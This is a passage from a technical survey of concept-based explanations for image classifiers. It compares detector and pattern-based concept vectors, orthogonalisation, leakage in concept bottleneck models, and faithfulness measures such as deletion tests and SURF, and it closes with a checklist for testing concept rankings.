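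Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who has to decide where to remove tissue and so needs to know where a signal originates. A large classifier weight doesn't show this, since the classifier may use that location only to cancel noise. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses their formula for converting a detector into a displacement. For a single detector u, it is

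v = Σu / variance of u·x

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers in the embedding varies together. In the example it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), provided that firefighters and brightness vary independently. The conversion works in any coordinates because Σ changes along with the embeddings. In effect, the data set supplies the inner product.

Detectors can also learn things that merely accompany the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) started with detectors for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50, each trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For each detector, they collected pictures it wrongly labelled as containing the object and trained a second detector to recognise those pictures. The second detectors recognised the object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the originals, even though none of their positive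 examples contained it.

The average cosine between the two detectors for an object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the detectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some similarity was inevitable, because the original detectors had selected the training pictures for the second ones. But the 74% accuracy shows how much an object's surroundings can help identify it. All the original detectors also separated their training pictures perfectly. With so few pictures and so many numbers per picture, many different detectors can do that, and the training method determines which one the user gets.

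### Differences between averages

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the detector with what they call a pattern-based concept vector. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is simply

v = average embedding with the concept − average embedding without it

Doubling one dimension of the embedding doubles the same dimension of v but halves the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression. Noise that is independent of the concept averages out.

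To test the vectors against true displacements, the researchers added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped body parts of computer-generated birds, then measured how the embeddings moved. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer in angle to the true displacements than the detectors were. The detectors were better at telling whether the concept was present, which they are trained to do. The researchers therefore recommend detectors for post-hoc bottleneck models, where the activations have to be accurate and the new head can adapt to them.

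A more practical test was to remove a shortcut. The researchers trained skin-lesion classifiers on data in which 1% of the melanoma pictures, and no others, had a timestamp. They then trained the classifiers further with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp's concept vector. The table shows accuracy when every test picture has a timestamp:

| Network | Uncorrected | Best of four detectors | Pattern-based vector |
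|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

For VGG16, the choice of vector made a large difference, though it lowered performance by two percentage points on pictures without timestamps. For the other networks, the gain over the best detector was small. With real sticking plasters instead of inserted timestamps, the methods hardly differed, partly because the plasters had little effect on some of the networks.

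Averages have a weakness that matters for concept scores. The dot product of the class weights with this vector is

w_k·v = average logit with the concept − average logit without it

Pictures with firefighters often contain fire trucks, so their "fire truck" logit is high on average even if the firefighters themselves don't affect it. If 80% of the pictures with firefighters show a truck and 5% of the others do, the vector for "firefighter" also contains about 0.75 times the displacement for a truck. The score is well defined, and no invertible change affects it, but it combines the effect of the concept with the effects of whatever tends to appear with it.

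### Making the concept vectors perpendicular

One remedy is to make the concept vectors closer to perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) does this by starting from pattern-based vectors and training them further with a penalty on the cosines between them. On photographs of celebrities, the original vector for "necktie" overlapped with those for other attributes common in pictures of men. Moving an image generator's internal representation along this vector gave some faces a moustache or glasses as well as a tie. The retrained vector added the tie with much less effect on the other attributes.

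On average, the vectors recognised their concepts about as well as before, but recognition improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". If the penalty is too strong, the vectors end up perpendicular to each other but unrelated to their concepts. The method also needs an embedding with many more dimensions than there are concepts.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use a formula instead of training. With the concept vectors as the columns of a matrix V, Löwdin orthogonalisation computes

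V* = V S^(−1/2), where S = VᵀV

The matrix S contains the dot products between all pairs of concept vectors. The result is the set of perpendicular unit vectors closest overall to the original set, so no concept gets priority over the others.

Their method uses these vectors to find pictures that show a concept and the patches where it appears. It then hides those patches and measures how the classifier's output changes. To check the resulting rankings, the researchers compared them with rankings from hiding regions that annotators or a segmentation program marked. The table shows the rank correlations for a ResNet-18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In all of these runs, the researchers first subtracted the average text embedding.

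| Source of the concept vectors | Faces: original | Faces: perpendicular | Scenes: original | Scenes: perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.526 | 0.615 | 0.300 | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 0.371 | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.322 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.197 | 0.180 |
| Perception | 0.573 | 0.498 | 0.245 | 0.223 |

On faces, orthogonalising clearly helped SigLIP and clearly hurt CLIP and Perception. On scenes the differences were small, and when the average wasn't subtracted, orthogonalising improved all four encoders. A user therefore can't assume that perpendicular vectors are better. The test doesn't involve class weights, so it shows only whether the vectors find the right pictures and patches.

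When one uses perpendicular vectors for concept scores, each concept's score depends on which other concepts are on the list. In the running example, "firefighter" and "feathers" are already perpendicular, so with a list of those two, the "peafowl" score of "firefighter" stays at 0.6. If the list contains "firefighter" and "red" instead, the formula turns their vectors away from each other, to (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). The "peafowl" score of "firefighter" rises to 0.89, and that of "red" falls from 0 to −0.45, so "red" seems to count against a peafowl only because "firefighter" is on the list.

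Near-synonyms make this worse. The vectors for "dog" and "canine" point in almost the same direction, and making them perpendicular turns each about 45° away from their shared direction. The small and possibly accidental difference between them then accounts for half of each vector's squared length. Tokas and colleagues advise against including such pairs in the concept list. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and S^(−1/2) does not exist.

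Whether two vectors are at right angles also depends on the coordinates. This is a minor problem in SigLIP's own space, because training fixes the lengths of the embeddings. In an ordinary classifier, doubling the second dimension leaves the displacements for "firefighter" and "feathers" only 54° apart. Orthogonalising them would then change their scores in the stretched network but not in the original, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

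## Testing whether a ranking describes the model

A method that gives every concept a score of zero passes every invariance test described so far, and so does one that lists the concepts alphabetically. Invariance rules out rankings that depend on an arbitrary choice of weights or units, but many wrong rankings are also invariant. Testing whether a ranking describes a particular classifier requires comparing it with what that classifier does.

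### Deleting concepts

Researchers usually compare rankings with the deletion test, which removes concepts in order of importance, or the insertion test, which adds them instead. Akash and colleagues use deletion to measure whether the top concepts are necessary for the prediction, and insertion to measure whether they are sufficient. The two tests can favour different methods. On 500 ImageNet classes, their own method lost to its closest rival at deletion but beat it at insertion, by 0.973 to 0.952.

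Researchers have no agreed way of deleting a concept. Among the methods that Kumar and Ahuja compare, ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible surroundings, and CRAFT leaves the image unchanged and sets the concept's activation to zero. A deletion should remove the whole concept and nothing else, but these methods may leave part of the concept behind or change something else. A grey patch in place of a firefighter, for example, still has the firefighter's outline. Setting the activation to zero can also mislead if zero doesn't mean "absent". On the scale where 1 meant that a firefighter was absent and 2 that one was present, it lowers the centred "fire truck" logit by 6, twice the effect of removing the firefighter.

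Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion can produce inputs unlike any real picture, on which a non-linear network behaves unpredictably. They cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by altering its behaviour only on such inputs. A linear head is more predictable, but the result of a deletion follows from the head's arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier treats real pictures without the concept.

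They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and avoid them. But a test that never changes the input cannot separate a cause from something that always accompanies it. Suppose that every picture of a fire truck contains a firefighter, no other picture does, and the classifier relies only on the truck. An explanation that credits the firefighter then reproduces every prediction, and only a picture with one and not the other exposes the mistake. Both objections concern crude ways of changing the input. Generating whole scenes with and without firefighters, as Păduraru and colleagues did, largely avoids them. Measuring the margin between two classes, as in the beagle experiments, also helps, because the margin stays the same when both scores shift by the same amount.

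### Surrogate Faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, leaves the input unchanged. It relies on a surrogate, a formula that turns an explanation back into outputs, which one then compares with the classifier's real outputs. For class k, the surrogate's logit is

ẑ_k = s_k1 u_k1 + s_k2 u_k2 + … + s_kr u_kr

where u_kj is the activation of the jth concept in the explanation of class k, and s_kj is the importance that the explanation gives it. Each class may have its own concepts. The formula has no parameters to train. This matters to Kumar and Ahuja because a person who wants to get from the explanation to the prediction has to do the same calculation in their head. They also want the importances to affect the result, and errors on every class to count.

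SURF consists of two errors, which the paper calls SURF_MAE and SURF_EMD:

logit error = average of |z_k − ẑ_k| over all pictures and classes

probability error = ½ × (sum of |p_k − p̂_k| over all classes), averaged over the pictures

The probability error is the share of the probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. The two errors can differ a lot. For the fire truck on the wet road, the logits were 10.2, 8.2 and 2.9. An explanation that leaves out "water" gives 10, 8 and 1.5, which is a logit error of 0.6. The probability error is only 0.0004, because the missing concept mainly affects "canoe", which had almost no probability.

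To check the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, whose vector points in the direction of the class weights and whose importance is their length. In a second version, they replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. In a third, they made the concept vectors random as well. They put the same explanations through two older measures, which the inventors of ICE and ConceptSHAP had used to evaluate those methods. Each cell in the table gives the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the classifier chose the same class, followed by the probability error:

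| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it to the original head. The calculation doesn't use the importances, so random ones still get a perfect result. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding, and this network can learn to classify from random concepts as long as they carry some information about the picture. The 9.0% it gives the perfect explanation may just be the result of failed training, since the starting learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times Adam's usual default.

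SURF passes the check, although part of its response is probably due to scale. If the class weights have norms much greater than 1, random importances between 0 and 1 shrink all the logits and flatten the probabilities. The rank correlation between the classifier's ordering of the classes and the surrogate's fell from 1.00 to 0.13, which is better evidence of damage because shrinking all the logits equally would not affect it.

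Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that extract their own concepts, using the same kind of network and five concepts per class:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
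| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The last four methods look worse when compared with the randomisation check, where the completely random explanation had a logit error of 3.17. That explanation's outputs for the correct class were close to zero on average, so a method that gave every concept a score of zero would probably have matched it.

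In estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's own estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. Adding concepts doesn't reliably help, since only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more of them, and both levelled off.

Some of these methods were not designed for this formula. CRAFT's importance scores have no sign, so multiplying them by activations could not give a logit even if they ranked the concepts correctly. Most methods also extract a class's concepts only from images of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja point out that such concepts reconstruct images of other classes poorly. A large error therefore shows that a reader cannot calculate the outputs from the explanation, but not necessarily that the ranking is wrong.

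### Raw and centred scores under SURF

Suppose an explanation of the wet-road picture includes all three concepts. With the raw scores, the surrogate reproduces the logits exactly, so the logit error and the probability error are both zero. With the centred scores, it gives 3.1, 1.1 and −4.2, each 7.1 below the classifier's logit. The logit error is therefore 7.1, but the probability error is still zero.

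The shifted weights gave logits of 4.4, 2.4 and −2.9. The same centred explanation has a logit error of 1.3 relative to these, although the classifier makes the same predictions as before. One of ICE's metrics, the error on the correct class divided by the size of that class's logit, falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

The probability error, the agreement on the top class and the rank correlation depend only on the differences between a picture's logits. If every class uses the same concept vectors, subtracting a summary m_j from each concept's scores lowers all the surrogate's logits for a picture by the same amount. Raw scores, centred scores and scores above the minimum, as in BEE, therefore give identical results on all three metrics. When each class has its own concept vectors, as with most of the methods in the benchmark, each set of vectors rebuilds the embedding differently. Subtracting the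 same m_j from every class's scores can then shift their surrogate logits by different amounts, which can change the metrics, including the probability error.

With shared concept vectors, SURF cannot show whether centred or raw scores are more faithful. The raw scores have a lower logit error, but only because the classifier's logits still contain the average that centring removes. Centring both sets of logits before comparing them makes the errors equal.

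### Whether the top concepts are in the picture

When an explanation gives "white throat" as the main reason for a prediction, readers will expect the bird to have one. Aysel and colleagues tested whether top-ranked concepts were present in the pictures, using a post-hoc bottleneck model for the 200 bird species. For each picture, they ranked 112 concepts by weight times activation and checked the top ones against the human labels. The top concept was present in 55.4% of correctly classified pictures and 49.3% of all test pictures. Of the top five concepts for correctly classified pictures, 45.8% were present. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

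They also tested whether the labelled position of the relevant body part fell within the most active region of the concept's heat map. For the top concept, it fell within the most active twelfth of the picture 13.3% of the time and within the most active half 59.0% of the time. If body parts were spread evenly over the pictures, random regions of those sizes would contain the body part about 8% and 50% of the time, so the heat maps did only a little better than chance.

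These results cast doubt on the names of the concepts, but less clearly on the ranking. An absent concept can add to a logit in two ways. The detector may respond by mistake, but its contribution to the logit is still real. Or the activation and the weight may both be negative, which makes their product positive, so the lack of a white throat counts in favour of the class. In both cases the list misleads the reader, even though the contributions are correct.

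The test also uses the uncorrected weights of a softmax classifier. Adding a large constant to the weight of "black eye" for every species changes no prediction, but it makes "black eye" the top concept in most pictures if the concept's activation is positive in most of them. Since most birds have black eyes, the measured presence of the top concept then rises towards 100%.

Another of their tests has the same weakness. It takes the cosine between a concept's weights for all the species and the human labels for those species. "Black eye" scored −0.63. But if nearly every species has black eyes, the labels are nearly all the same, and the sign of the cosine mostly reflects whether the average weight is positive or negative, which the predictions don't determine.

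### Leakage

In a bottleneck model, a concept activation can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not stop it from encoding other things. In principle, the "wing colour" unit could encode the whole picture, as long as one could still read the wing colour from it.

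Almudévar and colleagues left useful properties off the list of concepts to show that a bottleneck model can use information its concepts don't describe. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes, the model had to name an object's shape, and the list omitted the colours of the floor and wall. An ordinary bottleneck model named the shape correctly every time. When they added a penalty to discourage each unit from carrying information beyond its own concept, accuracy fell to 30.1% at the strongest setting. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy had therefore come from information that no listed concept described. Its activations also contained some information about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

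Leakage also spoils interventions, because when a user corrects a "wing colour" activation, the correction overwrites any other information the unit encoded. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting several concepts sometimes made the class prediction worse.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for leakage by swapping parts between models. They train several models with the same list of concepts, then connect the concept detector of one to the classifier head of another. If "red" means red in both models, the swap should do little harm. In a task with coloured shapes and five classes, they varied how much the training rewarded correct concepts:

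| Weight on correct concepts | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy after the swap | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 20% in the third column and about 50% in the last. In the bottom row, the model classifies almost perfectly with concepts whose names are almost meaningless. Training one detector with five heads at once raised the accuracy after the swap from 26.1% to 48.6% in the middle row. On the 200 bird species, with full weight on correct concepts, swapping lowered the standard model's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

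The swap test can miss a shortcut that all the models share. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Separately trained detectors could all learn to respond to the blue, and they would then be interchangeable.

For the state of current models, the most recent comparison is by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*. They tested six bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts. Three were hard models, whose heads receive only 0 or 1 for each concept, and three were soft models, which pass on more detailed values. They measure the leakage of one concept as

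(I(predicted concept; class) − I(true concept; class)) / H(class)

and count negative values as zero. Here H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the concept is known. The hard models leaked almost nothing, and the soft ones consistently leaked more.

This formula considers concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that only several activations together reveal. Comparing classification accuracies gives a cruder indication of how much it might miss. PartImageNet labels 40 parts of objects, too few to distinguish its 158 classes, and a model given the true labels classifies only about 12% of the pictures correctly. The hard models classified 9% to 10% correctly and the soft models 71% to 75%, although both kinds predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't show that the named concepts drive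 the predictions.

Hard models are unreliable in some respects. Alshami and colleagues tested six of them on pictures of birds in which one attribute had been swapped for another, and all six detected the new attribute less than 35% of the time. The models may have memorised which attributes go together in each species.

Heat maps for the concepts mostly missed the labelled part. With Grad-CAM, 26% to 40% of the positive values fell on the labelled part in bird images, but only 6% to 7% did in Pascal-Part, a dataset with smaller parts. The models' ranking depended heavily on the heat-map method, so these figures are better evidence of a general weakness than of which model is best.

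The benchmark also includes a deletion test, which removes concepts in order of how much setting each one's activation to zero changes the correct class's logit. Zero is a natural choice for the hard models, where it means "absent", but not for the soft ones. A common shift can also change the order of removal for a softmax head. On the birds, one soft model, which represents each concept by 16 numbers, was far less sensitive to deletion than the others. Its evidence seems to be spread over many concepts. If so, a short list of top concepts leaves out much of it.

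### A procedure for checking a ranking

Someone with access to a classifier's weights can run the following checks. The first four need no new pictures.

1. Add the same random vector to the weights of every class, confirm that the probabilities stay the same, and compute the ranking again. If the ranking changes, it depends on the average that the predictions leave open, and the scores need centring or a foil. It is worth trying several vectors about as long as a typical class's weights, because a single one may happen to be perpendicular to the top concepts. Skip this step for a head with independent sigmoid outputs.

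2. Multiply each concept's activation by a random positive number and divide its scores by the same number. Then add a constant to each activation and correct the biases. A ranking that changes depends on the concepts' units or zero points. That is acceptable only if these mean something, such as 0 for absent and 1 for present.

3. Split some classes into near-duplicates, or remove a few. Centred scores will change, as they did with the extra boats, and this is not an error. But if the top concept depends on whether boats form one class or five, comparisons with named foils will be more informative than a single ranking.

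4. Add random concepts to the list. With an embedding of 768 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the class weights, positive or negative, and the highest of 1,000 such cosines will be around 0.12. A named concept below that level is hard to tell from noise. Text embeddings tend to share some directions, so for them unrelated words are a fairer comparison than random vectors. If the scores of the original concepts change, they depend on what else is on the list. Finally, replace the whole list with random concepts. If the accuracy or faithfulness score stays high, it is no evidence for the named concepts.

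5. Add the concept to realistic pictures, or remove it, and compare the change in the log-ratio of the probabilities with the change that the score predicts. For "firefighter", also make a second set of pictures with the same number of people in ordinary clothes. If "fire truck" gains as much from them, the classifier is responding to people in general. If the activation of "firefighter" hardly moves when a firefighter appears, the detector has probably learned something else, such as the truck in the background, and the concept has the wrong name. If the activation rises as it should but the log-ratio does not, the score is wrong.
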